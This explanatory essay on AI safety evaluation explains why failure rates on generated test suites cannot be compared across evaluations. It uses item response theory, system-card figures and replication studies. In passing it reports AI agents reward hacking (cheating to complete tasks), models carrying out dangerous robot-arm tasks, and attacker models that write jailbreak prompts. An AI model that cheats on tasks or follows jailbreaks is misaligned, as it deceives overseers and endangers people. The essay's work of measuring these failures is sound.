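# Why failure rates from generated test suites do not transfer between evaluations

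## What does a failure rate on a test suite claim?

AI developers and outside testers check how safe a language model is by giving it many prompts and counting the bad responses. A bad response might be a recipe for a nerve agent, encouragement of self-harm or, if the model can operate a computer, the deletion of files the user wanted to keep. They usually publish the count as a percentage for each category of harm. AI companies include these percentages in system cards, the safety documents they release with new models.

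The Production Benchmarks in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for example, are conversations that represent difficult cases from real use of the company's products. OpenAI introduced them because recent models were passing nearly everything in its older Standard evaluations, and built them around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well. Next to the results, OpenAI warns, "Error rates are not representative of average production traffic." It adds that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare the scores directly with those that appear only in earlier cards.

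OpenAI rejects the failure rate as an estimate of how often things go wrong in use, but still uses it to rank models within a single table. It lists earlier models beside the new one to show relative performance, and concludes that Astra did as well as or better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, across all the safety evaluations.

### From generator to percentage

An item is one test prompt or scenario, together with the rule for scoring the response. A test suite is a set of items that a tester gives to a model, combining the results into one score. In a generated suite, the items come from a process that the tester could run again to get more. The process may be a template with blanks, a language model that writes prompts, an attacker model that searches for prompts that break another model's defences, or a filter on real users' conversations.

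The Production Benchmarks are built by filtering conversations. If a tester keeps the ones that existing models handled badly, those models will fail many of them. The Astra card's static jailbreak suite goes further, because attacker models wrote its prompts to defeat past GPT models. The tester wants a suite hard enough to tell models apart, so when models start passing everything, the tester picks harder items and the failure rate jumps, though no model has become less safe.

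The generator's output then becomes a fixed list of items in categories. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5, an earlier model, describes the Production Benchmarks as multilingual conversations, mostly with several rounds of prompt and response. The categories can be small. OpenAI doesn't list item counts beside its tables, but every extremism score it gave its reasoning models this year is a multiple of 1/53, so that category probably holds 53 conversations, and one extra failure would move the score by almost two percentage points.

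Next, the tester collects the model's responses under particular settings. OpenAI runs the Production Benchmarks without its system-level safeguards, the separate filters that would catch some bad outputs before users saw them. For an August release, described in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), it ran the safety evaluations at the lowest available reasoning setting because most people use the model that way. The resulting failure rate is for the model at that setting and without those filters.

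A judge then decides whether each response counts as a failure. The judge may be a person, a program or another model. For the Production Benchmarks, it is a language model that applies OpenAI's usage policies. Judges make mistakes, and a response wrongly marked as a failure raises the failure rate as much as an unsafe one does. In April, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5 failed 13.2% of the hate items and 17.8% of the harassment items. A footnote attributes the hate score to requests for translations of hateful text, which OpenAI's policies allow. In July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reported a failure rate of zero for GPT-5.5 on hate, a category that by then included harassment. OpenAI does not explain the drop.

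The last step is an average. Write *x* = 1 for an item on which the judge found the response unsafe and *x* = 0 otherwise. For a suite of *n* items the failure rate is

*r* = (*x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ) / *n*.

OpenAI publishes the share of safe responses, 1 − *r*, which we convert here to the failure rate, *r*. When the failures come from attacks, testers usually call *r* the attack success rate.

This formula gives every item the same weight, regardless of how hard it is or how rarely a user would write anything like it. Suppose a model fails 2% of easy items and 50% of hard ones. With the same judge, its expected failure rate is 6.8% on a suite of 90 easy items and 10 hard ones, and 26% on a suite of 50 easy and 50 hard. Exam marks also depend on how hard the questions are. Item response theory, the statistical theory behind modern educational testing, deals with this by estimating each question's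 difficulty separately from each student's ability.

### What readers add to the number

"This model failed 12 of these 100 items" is a descriptive claim about one model at one setting, on one list of items, scored by one judge. It can be wrong, as the translation footnote shows, but it requires no assumptions about prompts outside the list.

But people almost always read a failure rate to find out whether the model is safe, whether it is safer than another model, and what it will do when they use it. Answering any of these questions requires information that the 100 items don't supply.

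Some publications use failure rates to support claims about safety in general. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the short public summary of the Astra release, calls the model "significantly safer in higher-risk scenarios". It mentions that the requests were challenging and came from production and from human testers who tried to provoke failures, but it leaves out the warnings about traffic and about earlier cards. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) goes further by introducing an index that merges five evaluations into one safety number, to help users and decision-makers choose between models. A reader who takes such a number as a measure of safety in general must assume that the items represent a much larger set of possible requests, the item population, and that the five evaluations deserve their weights.

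Claims about how often a model fails in use are the easiest to get wrong, often because of a few words. *GPT-6 Astra Stabbed A Doll 17 Times* (Leong, 2026) reports on a benchmark that put models in charge of a robot arm. According to the article's summary, leading models preferred to carry out dangerous physical tasks "up to 97% of the time". That figure is a percentage of the benchmark's tasks, not of the hours a robot spends at work. A model could fail 97% of such tasks and still cause very few accidents in a warehouse where nobody gives it tasks like these.

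A model's failure rate on a test suite can be far higher than its failure rate in ordinary use. GPT-5.6 Sol failed 5.2% of the sexual-content items in OpenAI's July Production Benchmarks. In the same card, OpenAI had the model answer a sample of real past conversations and estimated that about 0.07% of its responses in ChatGPT would break the sexual-content policy. The suite's rate is about 75 times as high. For harassment, the April figures for GPT-5.5 were 17.8% on the suite and about 0.056% in traffic, a ratio of more than 300. Part of the gap exists because the suite's items are harder, and part because most conversations have nothing to do with sex or harassment. The ratios differ too much for any single divisor to convert suite rates into traffic rates. The blogger thezvi, reviewing the July card in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the traffic estimates because, for most of these categories, the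 blogger cared more about typical performance than about adversarial prompts.

A failure rate can also be read as a claim about how one model compares with another. But a 6% failure rate on one suite can't be compared directly with 8% on another, even though both are on a scale from 0% to 100%. Each is a percentage of its own suite's items, and there is no standard for how hard an item should be.

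Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of one testing company's results, lists failure rates for Google's Gemini 4 Neon of 5.7% for chemical misuse, 6.2% for biological misuse and 8.0% for reward hacking (cheating to complete a task). The misuse figures are the chance that an attack breaks the safeguards within one attempt, while the reward hacking figure is the share of ordinary work runs in which the agent cheated. Because these rates measure different things, they don't show that Neon performs worst on reward hacking. Comparing Neon's 5.7% on chemical misuse with the 1.4% of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra is much more reasonable, since both models faced the same benchmark, but applying that result to a different set of attacks would still require an argument.

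### Level, order and direction

Whether a failure rate "transfers" depends on which part of the result someone wants to carry over. Here, *r*(M, S) is the failure rate of model M on suite S, and T is another suite or real use.

- The level transfers if *r*(M, S) is close to *r*(M, T): a model that fails 5% here fails about 5% there.
- The order of models transfers if the model with the lower rate on S also has the lower rate on T.
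- The direction of change transfers if a new version that improves on its predecessor on S also improves on it on T.

Two models can keep the same ranking across test suites even when their failure rates change. If one model fails 5% of a suite and another fails 10%, and they fail 40% and 60% of a harder suite, the first model is ahead both times. But "half as many failures", the sort of claim that appears in announcements, is true only on the first suite.

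Direction needs separate treatment from order, even though it can be seen as a special case that compares two versions instead of two models. The developer usually builds the new version after seeing where the old one failed, and may have fixed those failures and little else. If the tester chose the items because older models failed them, a new model will also tend to look better even if it is no safer overall. The evidence for the three claims differs too, so a study that supports one may not settle the others.

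Evidence in OpenAI's own documents suggests that the level of a failure rate does not transfer well between evaluations. On severe or high-risk biology prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol's failure rate was 5.7% in OpenAI's ordinary refusal evaluation, 89.7% in the static jailbreak suite and 34% in the outside test that SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes. The three tests differ in their scoring rules as well as their prompts. The level can also change between reports on a suite with the same name. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (May 2026) gives that model a failure rate of 29.7% on gore, while OpenAI reported 39.6% in August.

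The models' ranking was more consistent than their failure rates across those two documents. Both include GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, and in seven of the eight categories, the model that was ahead in May was also ahead in August. In the eighth, hate, they tied in August with no failures. This is a fairly easy test, since both suites came from the same company under the same name, and it covers only two models.

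A different pair of OpenAI's models fared worse. The April and July cards both compare GPT-5.4 Thinking with GPT-5.5:

| Category | GPT-5.4, April and July | GPT-5.5, April | GPT-5.5, July | Same model ahead? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent illicit behaviour | 2.9% | 2.1% | 6.0% | no |
| Nonviolent illicit behaviour | 0.0% | 0.7% | 1.3% | yes |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 7.5% | 7.5% | yes |
| Hate | 5.7% | 13.2% | 0.0% | no |
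| Self-harm | 1.3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | yes |
| Gore ("violence" in April) | 16.9% | 15.4% | 20.0% | no |
| Sexual | 6.7% | 7.5% | 5.6% | no |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 5.9% | 6.2% | yes |

The order flipped in half the categories, but some of these flips are tiny. The gore scores are consistent with a set of 65 conversations. If that was the size, GPT-5.4 failed 11, while GPT-5.5 failed 10 and then 13. A gap that small can easily be chance.

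The table's scores for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 are identical in April and July to the third decimal, while GPT-5.5's changed in seven of eight categories. The older models' scores match even for hate, which by July was supposed to include the old harassment items. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI copied these scores forward and retested only GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 itself may also have changed, since OpenAI says it uses the latest version of each model. If OpenAI did copy the older scores, even two columns of one table can come from different versions of the test, so comparing models within a table, which OpenAI's warnings don't rule out, is less reliable than it looks.

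There is less evidence on whether failure rates on the suite and in real traffic change in the same direction, and the available evidence shows poor agreement. Between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the failure rate on sexual-content items fell slightly, from 5.6% to 5.2%. OpenAI's forecast for real traffic rose from 0.05% to 0.07%, one of only two changes it found statistically significant. The fall on the suite is small enough to be noise, so the suite may have missed a change rather than contradicted the forecast.

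In simulated conversations about self-harm for the August release, the share of unsafe messages rose from 3.3% with the model then in use to 9.9% with the new GPT-5.6 Sol, a statistically significant increase. When OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad responses about self-harm. Perhaps the simulated users were unlike real ones, or the trial was too small to detect a rare problem. OpenAI said it would investigate the disparity.

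## How does item response theory separate the model from the test?

Lord observed in *A Theory of Test Scores* (1952) that the same group of people can look mostly incompetent on one test and highly competent on another test of the same ability. He wanted a measure of a person's ability that would stay the same when the test items changed, and a reader of failure rates needs the same kind of measure.

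Item response theory separates the test-taker from the test by modelling each response instead of the total score. It gives each test-taker a number for ability and each item one or two numbers of its own, and a formula turns these into the probability of a correct answer. In a safety evaluation, the test-takers are language models and a safe response counts as correct.

### The two-parameter model

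The standard formula, the two-parameter logistic model, is

P(safe) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

- P(safe) is the probability that the judge marks a given language model's response to a given item as safe.
- θ (theta) is the language model's ability. The word comes from educational testing, and here a higher θ means safer, not cleverer. Nobody observes θ directly.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which a model has an even chance of responding safely.
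- *a* is the item's discrimination, which sets how quickly the chance of a safe response rises as ability passes *b*.
- σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability. σ(0) is 50%, σ(1) is 73.1%, σ(2) is 88.1% and σ(3) is 95.3%.

The higher an item's discrimination (*a*), the more it separates models just above its difficulty from models just below it. If one model is half a unit above the item's difficulty and another is half a unit below, they respond safely 62% and 38% of the time when *a* = 1. The rates are 82% and 18% when *a* = 3, but 52% and 48% when *a* = 0.2, so that last item barely distinguishes the two models.

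The formula is simpler in log-odds. The odds of a safe response are P(safe) divided by P(unsafe), and their logarithm is *a*(θ − *b*). When *a* = 1, one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds by e, about 2.72, on any item.

Lord used the cumulative normal curve in place of σ. Birnbaum (1968), in *Some Latent Trait Models*, developed the theory for the logistic curve, which is easier to handle mathematically and, after rescaling, differs from the normal curve by less than one percentage point everywhere. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, apply the same two-parameter formula to language models' responses on safety benchmarks.

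If every item has the same discrimination, the formula becomes the Rasch model, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. In *On General Laws and the Meaning of Measurement in Psychology*, Rasch (1961) started from the requirement that a comparison between two people should not depend on which items the tester used, and a comparison between two items should not depend on which people answered them. The Rasch model meets this requirement because the log-odds gap between two test-takers is the same on every item.

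But real items usually differ in discrimination. Birnbaum found that, in five educational tests taken by 3,805 people, the items' correlations with the total score varied at least five times as much as chance would explain. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also rejected the assumption of equal discrimination on all eight of their safety benchmarks.

Letting *a* vary has two drawbacks. First, the log-odds gap between models A and B becomes *a*(θ_A − θ_B), which changes from item to item. Second, the number of failures no longer determines the estimate of θ. Under the Rasch model, two language models that fail the same number of items on one suite get the same estimate, whichever items they failed. In the two-parameter model, a failure on a highly discriminating item lowers the estimate more.

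*The Bit Scale* (Wallmark and Wiberg, 2025) lists the usual three assumptions behind both models. A single ability underlies all the responses, and a higher ability always means a better chance on every item. The third assumption, local independence, is that responses are independent once ability is known, so failure on one item doesn't help predict the result on another. Responses can still be correlated across a group of test-takers, because their abilities differ. But twenty rewordings of one jailbreak prompt would probably violate local independence, since a model that fails on one is likely to fail on the rest, whatever its θ.

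### Estimating ability and difficulty together

The tester estimates θ, *a* and *b* from a table with one row per language model and one column per item, where each cell is marked safe or unsafe. For any guess at the parameters, the formula gives the probability of the result in each cell. Because of local independence, the tester can multiply these probabilities to get the probability of the whole table. Software then searches for the parameters that make the observed table most probable.

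One way to search is to alternate. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo (2018), in *Analysing Results from AI Benchmarks*, describe Birnbaum's version, which they used on game-playing programs:

1. Start with rough abilities, such as each system's number of successes.
2. Treat those abilities as correct and estimate the item parameters.
3. Treat the item parameters as correct and estimate the abilities again.
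4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until a stopping rule ends the search.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a more modern method, marginal maximum likelihood. It treats the models' abilities as draws from a bell curve and averages over that curve while estimating the items, so the item estimates don't depend on a separate ability estimate for each model. The software then finds each model's most probable ability, given the item estimates.

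Item response theory can separate the model from the test only if the results overlap, for example because some model has taken both suites. Suppose model A fails 12% of one suite, model B fails 12% of another, and no model has taken both. A could be a safe model tested on hard items or an unsafe model tested on easy ones, and the failure rates can't show which. Now suppose a third model takes both suites and fails 5% of the first and 30% of the second. The second suite is evidently harder. A failed more often than the third model on the first suite, and B failed less often than the third model on the second, so B is probably safer than A.

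Some item parameters cannot be estimated from the results alone. When every model passes an item, the fit keeps improving as *b* falls, so no finite difficulty is best. When all the safer models pass an item and all the others fail it, the fit keeps improving as *a* rises. Both problems are more common when few models take the test, and safety evaluations have far fewer test-takers than school exams do. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues therefore dropped items on which every model got the same result and added a penalty on extreme parameter values for the rest.

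### Two models, two suites

With the item parameters in hand, the tester can work out the failure rate to expect. The chance of failing item *i* is 1 − σ(*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ)), and the expected failure rate on a suite of *n* items is the average of these chances:

E[*r*] = (1/*n*) × Σ [1 − σ(*a*ᵢ(θ − *b*ᵢ))].

The failure rate depends on the language model's θ and on the difficulty and discrimination of every item in the suite, so the rate alone cannot identify θ or the item parameters. For example, a model at θ = 0 fails 11.9% of items with *b* = −2, and a much safer model at θ = 3 fails the same share of items with *b* = 1.

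The same dependence distorts comparisons between models. Here are two models, one unit of ability apart, on an easy and a hard suite where every item has *a* = 1.

| Suite | Model at θ = 1 fails | Model at θ = 0 fails | Difference | Ratio | Log-odds gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, *b* = −2 | 4.7% | 11.9% | 7.2 points | 2.5 | 1 |
| Hard, *b* = 1 | 50.0% | 73.1% | 23.1 points | 1.5 | 1 |

The safer model has 60% fewer failures on the easy suite and only 32% fewer on the hard one, although the drop in percentage points is three times as large on the hard suite. Which suite seems to show the bigger gap therefore depends on whether readers compare ratios or differences, even though the two models haven't changed. Of the three measures, only the gap in log-odds is the same on both suites.

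It would be convenient if testers could convert every published failure rate to log-odds and compare those. That works when all of a suite's items are equally difficult and equally discriminating, but real suites are mixed. If all items have *b* = 0, the two models fail 26.9% and 50%, and the log-odds gap is 1. Now keep the average difficulty at 0 but let the difficulties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The safer model's expected failure rate rises to 35.2% while the other's stays at 50%, and the log-odds gap between the overall rates shrinks to 0.61. (A common approximation divides the gap by √(1 + π*s*²/8), where *s* is the standard deviation of the difficulties, and gives 0.62.)

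The gap shrinks because a mixed suite has many items that both models nearly always pass and many that both nearly always fail, and these items pull the overall rates together. *The Relation of Test Score to the Ability Underlying the Test* (Lord, 1952) made the corresponding point about exams. If all items are equally discriminating, a test with varied difficulties separates people near any single ability level less well than a test whose items all suit that level.

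Responses to individual items can be used to compare two models independently of item difficulty, which overall failure rates don't allow. In *An Individualistic Approach to Item Analysis*, Rasch considered only the items on which exactly one of two test-takers succeeds. Under the Rasch model, item difficulty cancels out of the probability that a given test-taker is the one who succeeded. For our two models, when exactly one fails an item, it is the less safe one 73.1% of the time, whether the item is easy or hard.

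A tester can therefore estimate the gap in ability between two models by counting the items that only one of them failed, without estimating any item's difficulty. If the safer model alone failed 10 items and the other alone failed 27, the estimated gap is ln(27/10), or 0.99. Rasch thought this method impractical for comparing people because exams usually have few items, but safety suites often have hundreds. The method requires both models' results on each item, so testers can't use it when developers publish only the two overall percentages.

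### When the order of models can change

Difficulty changes the size of the gap between models, but it can't change which one is ahead. The proof is short. Let A be safer than B, so that θ_A > θ_B, and let every discrimination be positive. Then for every item *i*, whatever its difficulty,

*a*ᵢ(θ_A − *b*ᵢ) > *a*ᵢ(θ_B − *b*ᵢ).

Because σ is increasing, A has a higher probability of a safe response on every item. A suite's expected failure rate is the average of its items' failure probabilities, so A's is lower on every suite. This holds for any increasing σ, whatever its exact shape. Birnbaum notes that if each item's curve rises with ability, the whole distribution of scores also moves up, not just its average.

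The proof is about expected failure rates, but observed rates are noisy. If the earlier models at θ = 1 and θ = 0 are tested on 20 independent items with *b* = −2, the safer model has the higher failure rate about 12% of the time. With 53 items, the probable size of OpenAI's extremism category, this happens about 6% of the time. A tester who compared the two models in eight separate categories of 53 items each would see at least one false reversal 39% of the time. Reversals would be more common between models with closer abilities, so some of those between OpenAI's April and July tables would be unsurprising even if its models had clear and stable abilities.

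A reversal too large to be noise means that one of the assumptions has failed, perhaps the assumption that there is only one ability. For example, model A might fail 2% of weapons items and 20% of self-harm items, while model B fails 10% and 5%. On a suite with 80 weapons items and 20 self-harm items, A's expected failure rate is 5.6% and B's is 9%. If the proportions are swapped, A's rate is 16.4% and B's is 6%. Neither model is safer in general, and the mix of items determines which one has the lower failure rate. This is a realistic worry, since Fonseca Rivera and colleagues needed three abilities to describe their eight benchmarks.

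The other possibility is that an item has no single difficulty that applies to all models, which psychometricians call differential item functioning. If a developer trains a model on a published test item, that item becomes easier for that model than its θ would predict, but not for other models. An attack prompt tuned against one model may be harder for that model than for an equally safe rival.

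*CurveShift* (2026) describes why this can be difficult to detect, using data on AI agents in which newer models did well on hard tasks. The hard tasks may have become easier specifically for newer models, or they may discriminate sharply between more and less able models, and the newer models are more able. In the fit, a change in one effect can be offset almost perfectly by a change in the other, because the newer models are mostly also the more able ones.

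The proof also requires positive discriminations. Safer models fail an item more often if its discrimination is negative. Martínez-Plumed and Hernández-Orallo say that a well-selected set of problems shouldn't contain such items, but a judge's mistakes could create them in a safety suite. If a judge wrongly marks permitted translations of hateful text as failures, the models that follow the developer's policy most faithfully could score worst on those items. A few such items would narrow the gap between models' failure rates, and many could reverse it.

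### Why θ has no natural zero

The zero point and unit of θ are arbitrary, so an estimate of θ is not an absolute measurement. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty leaves θ − *b* unchanged, so every probability stays the same. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving all the discriminations also leaves *a*(θ − *b*) unchanged. Because all these scales give the same probabilities, we cannot distinguish them from response data, however much we collect.

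The software has to choose a scale, and by convention it usually sets the average ability in the calibration cohort to 0 and the standard deviation to 1. Choi (2026), in *An Anchored Logistic Family for Bounded Trait Measurement and Growth*, points out that this defines θ = 0 relative to the other people in the sample. For language models, θ = 0 means about average for the cohort, whether its models were carefully trained or had hardly any safety training.

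Suppose a tester calibrates a suite on a broad cohort and puts a model at θ = 1. A second tester calibrates the same items on a safer cohort, whose mean on the first scale is 2 and whose standard deviation is 0.5. The second tester puts the same model at (1 − 2)/0.5 = −2. An item with *b* = 1 and *a* = 1 on the first scale has *b* = −2 and *a* = 0.5 on the second. Both calibrations give the model a 50% chance of responding safely to this item, but someone who saw only the two θs might think the model had become much less safe.

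If the two-parameter model holds in both groups, the two scales differ only by a stretch and a shift, as *Evaluating Different Equating Setups in the Continuous Item Pool Calibration* sets out:

θ₂ = *A*θ₁ + *B*, *b*₂ = *Ab*₁ + *B*, *a*₂ = *a*₁/*A*.

In the example, *A* = 2 and *B* = −4. Linking finds *A* and *B* from real data by using items or models that the two calibrations share. Without linking, θs from separate calibrations are no easier to compare than failure rates from separate suites.

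Even the spacing between abilities is partly a matter of convention. One can stretch some parts of the θ scale more than others without changing any response probability, if one gives up the logistic shape of the item curves. Lord (1974), in *The 'Ability' Scale in Item Characteristic Curve Theory*, used this freedom to remove an awkward correlation between difficulty and discrimination in six sets of test data. Assumptions made during fitting also affect the scale. When Wallmark and Wiberg fitted the results of one Swedish mathematics test, the variance of ability was 1.06 if they assumed a bell curve and 1.55 if they estimated the distribution from the data. So a model at θ = 2 isn't "twice as safe" as one at θ = 1, and a step from 0 to 1 needn't be the same amount of safety as a step from 1 to 2.

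With several abilities, the analyst must also choose the direction of the axes. *Item Response Theory* (2021) explains that rotating the axes, like shifting or stretching them, does not change the predicted responses. One analysis might use "refusal" and "truthfulness" as its two axes, while another describes the same data with two blends of them.

Some researchers have tried to build a scale with a meaningful zero. Rasch suggested measuring everything against one standard item, which a second tester could reuse. Choi examined a scale from 0 (failing every task in a defined domain) to 1 (mastering them all), but the estimates still depended on the calibration population. When Choi reanalysed data from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, people with perfect scores came out at 67%, 75% or 100% of mastery, depending on the estimation method.

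### Which items tell models apart

An item's usefulness for measuring ability depends on how hard it is for the model that takes it. Statisticians quantify this with the item's information, which in the two-parameter model is

*I*(θ) = *a*²P(1 − P),

where P is the probability of a safe response at ability θ. Information adds up across items, and the standard error of the estimated θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total.

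P(1 − P) is largest, at 0.25, when P is 50%, and falls towards zero as P approaches 0% or 100%. With *a* = 1, an item that a model passes 99% of the time has an information of 0.0099, so about 25 such items provide as much information as one that the model passes half the time. If the model fails each prompt 0.07% of the time, the rate OpenAI forecast for sexual content in ChatGPT, about 357 prompts are needed to provide the same information.

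For the model at θ = 1, 100 items from the hard suite in the table give a standard error of 0.2. The same number of items from the easy suite gives a standard error of 0.47, nearly half the gap that the tester wants to detect. Matching the hard suite's precision would take about 550 easy items.

High discrimination helps only if the item's difficulty is close to the model's level. Doubling *a* quadruples the information at θ = *b*, but two units away, an item with *a* = 2 gives about a third less information than one with *a* = 1, because the model's response to it is nearly certain.

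An item that every model in a cohort passes, or that every model fails, gives no information about which model is safer. This is the statistical case for OpenAI's decision to add harder tests. Easy items can still be valuable, because information measures only how well an item separates models, not how much harm a failure would cause. If an item is a plain request for nerve agent instructions, a regulator may care a great deal that all the models refused, and would want to know if the next one didn't.

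Among equally discriminating items, the ones a model fails half the time provide the most information about it, however safe the model is. Testers who want precise rankings therefore have good reason to prefer items that current models fail about half the time.

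## How does the way test items are made change the failure rate?

Testers can write items by hand, fill in templates, ask a language model for prompts, run an attacker model against a target model, or collect failures from real use. Each method is a generator that produces items with a distribution of difficulties and discriminations. A model's expected failure rate on the suite is its chance of failing averaged over that distribution, so changing the generator can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

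An item's discrimination (*a*) and difficulty (*b*) both affect the failure rate. Suppose all of a generator's items have *b* = 0. A model at θ = 1 fails 4.7% of them if *a* = 3, but 45% if *a* = 0.2. Vague or badly scored items tend to have low discrimination, which moves every model's failure rate towards 50%.

### Repeating a recipe

Even testers who closely follow an earlier procedure may produce items of a different difficulty. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used for almost ten years to compare image classifiers. They took images from the same website and a similar period, gave paid workers the original instructions for checking labels, and chose 10,000 new images. Accuracy was roughly 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new test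 set than on the original, and the best classifier's error rate rose from 17% to 28%.

Chance can't explain a drop of that size, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. A decade of tuning on the old images also seems an unlikely cause, because newer classifiers, which had presumably had the most tuning, lost slightly less accuracy than older ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they built a test set from only the easiest candidate images, they recovered the original accuracies almost exactly.

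The classifiers' ranking hardly changed, as item response theory predicts when a test gets harder and nothing else changes. The changes in log-odds also fit this prediction. The eight ImageNet classifiers in the paper's summary had original accuracies ranging from 35% to 83%, but the log-odds of a correct answer fell by between 0.50 and 0.62 for each of them.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom et al., 2020) traced most of the accuracy drop on a replication of the ImageNet test set to noise in the selection of images. The replication matched new images to old ones by how often workers agreed with the label, but a small group of workers gives only a rough estimate of that rate. Some images scored well by luck, so the new set was harder than the matching suggested.

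### Five kinds of generator

Most testers don't try to match an earlier suite's difficulty. What they put in and what they throw away push it up or down:

| Method | What goes in | What testers usually remove | Effect on difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-writing | Writers' ideas, often with a list of harms to cover | Unclear items and duplicates | Depends on the writers' skill and time |
| Templates | A scenario with blanks, and lists of words to fill them | Combinations that make no sense | Similar within a template, unless a blank changes the task |
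| Language-model generation | A description of the task, often with examples | Duplicates and malformed items | Often bunched around the middle |
| Attacker models | A target model and a goal | Prompts that the target resists | Up, especially for the target |
| Harvesting | Real conversations or old test results | Cases that existing models handled well | Up, especially for those models |

Two hand-written suites can differ a lot. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Application*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, compares two ways of spending 50 hours of testers' time. Fifty people could spend an hour each on many kinds of harm, or five experts could spend ten hours each on a single kind. The larger group covers more kinds of harm, while the experts write harder items.

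A chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab warns of three problems with test items written by language models. The models tend to write typical items, so very easy and very hard ones are scarce. They also write repetitive items, so a bank of 10,000 may hold far fewer distinct ones. A model may also leave out the kinds of prompt that its own model family handles badly. The chapter illustrates these problems with simulations, not real test results.

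It recommends checking generated items against 20 to 50 matched items by human writers. If the two sets of difficulties have a correlation above 0.8, the tester can correct for any constant gap and use the generated items. But a high correlation doesn't show that the difficulties are equally spread out. Suppose the average difficulty is 0 and every generated item is half as far from it as its human-written partner. The correlation is perfect, but a human-written item with difficulty *b* = 2 has a generated partner at *b* = 1. A model with ability θ = 1 fails 73% of human-written items at *b* = 2 and only 50% of their generated partners.

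Asking a language model for harder items may not help much, because language models are poor judges of difficulty. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) compared their ratings with the measured difficulty of items from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1 had the highest agreement score, 0.578, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. All the models had trouble recognising hard items, and the more advanced GPT 5.4 tended to rate items as easier than they were.

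### Same task, different writer

*ProEval* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) varied the generator while keeping the task and the test-taker fixed. Six language models wrote school maths problems and general reasoning questions for Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer. In the unguided version, the generator had no information about which questions were hard for Flash. In the guided version, a statistical model predicted which existing questions Flash would fail. The generator was given those questions and told to work out what they had in common and write a harder one.

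Flash's failure rates, with the simplest of the three guided methods, were:

| Generator | Maths, unguided | Maths, guided | Reasoning, unguided | Reasoning, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5 | 8.4% | 35.2% | 15.1% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 7.3% | 27.7% | 30.3% | 40.3% |
| GPT-4o | 5.8% | 31.6% | 12.4% | 35.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 4.5% | 27.4% | 10.7% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 3.4% | 22.5% | 8.3% | 27.1% |
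| Gemma 3 27B | 2.6% | 18.9% | 6.5% | 23.8% |

One model's failure rate on school maths can be 2.6% or 35.2%, depending on how the test items are made. Guidance raised the rate about four- to sevenfold, whichever model wrote the items.

Gemini 3 Pro needed examples that Flash was likely to fail in order to generate harder maths problems. The instruction to write something harder was not enough on its own. When Huang and colleagues kept the instructions but chose the examples at random, Flash failed 6.3% of the problems, slightly fewer than with no guidance at all.

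Five models answered questions from Gemini 3 Pro. Their order by failure rate was the same with and without guidance on maths, but not on reasoning. Without guidance, Flash had the highest failure rate of the five on the reasoning questions, at 30.3%, compared with 20.5% for Gemma 3 and 15.2% for Qwen3. With guidance, Gemma 3 failed 60.2% and Qwen3 45.3%, both more than Flash's 40.3%.

Some of these differences could come from wrong answer keys, since the generator also supplied the answers. The researchers solved 80 of the questions and found that Gemini 3 Pro had answered 90% correctly. On five of the eight it got wrong, Flash had given the same wrong answer, so real failures were scored as correct answers, not the reverse. But the researchers checked only Gemini 3 Pro's answers, and the weaker generators may have made different mistakes.

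### Keeping only the failures

A cruder way to get hard items is to generate many, run a model on them and keep the ones it fails. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (Peh, Dodgson and colleagues, 2026) reports that Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of expert-level academic questions, admitted a question only if leading models failed it. OpenAI used a similar kind of selection when it built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its models handled badly.

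Suppose a generator produces 1,000 items with *a* = 1, and their difficulties follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reference model at θ = 1 fails an item of difficulty *b* with probability *p* = 1 − σ(1 − *b*). Its average failure rate over the curve is 30.3%. The tester keeps only the items the model failed, about 303 of them, so the model's failure rate on the kept items is 100%.

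Now the tester runs the same model on the 303 items again. An item gets into the suite with probability *p*, and the model fails it a second time with probability *p*, if the two runs are independent given the item's difficulty. The expected failure rate on the fresh run is therefore

E[*p*²] / E[*p*] = 0.125 / 0.303 = 41%.

On a second run, the unchanged model passes about 178 of the items it failed before. The filter selected harder items, with an average difficulty of 0.59 instead of 0, which raised the failure rate from 30% to 41%. The remaining gap between 41% and 100% was due to bad luck on the run used to select the items. If the tester keeps only items that the model failed twice, the expected failure rate on a third run is 50%.

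Other models also do worse on the filtered suite:

| Model | All items | Filtered items, fresh run |
|---|---|---|
| θ = 0 | 50% | 62% |
| θ = 1, same ability as the reference model | 30% | 41% |
| θ = 2 | 16% | 23% |

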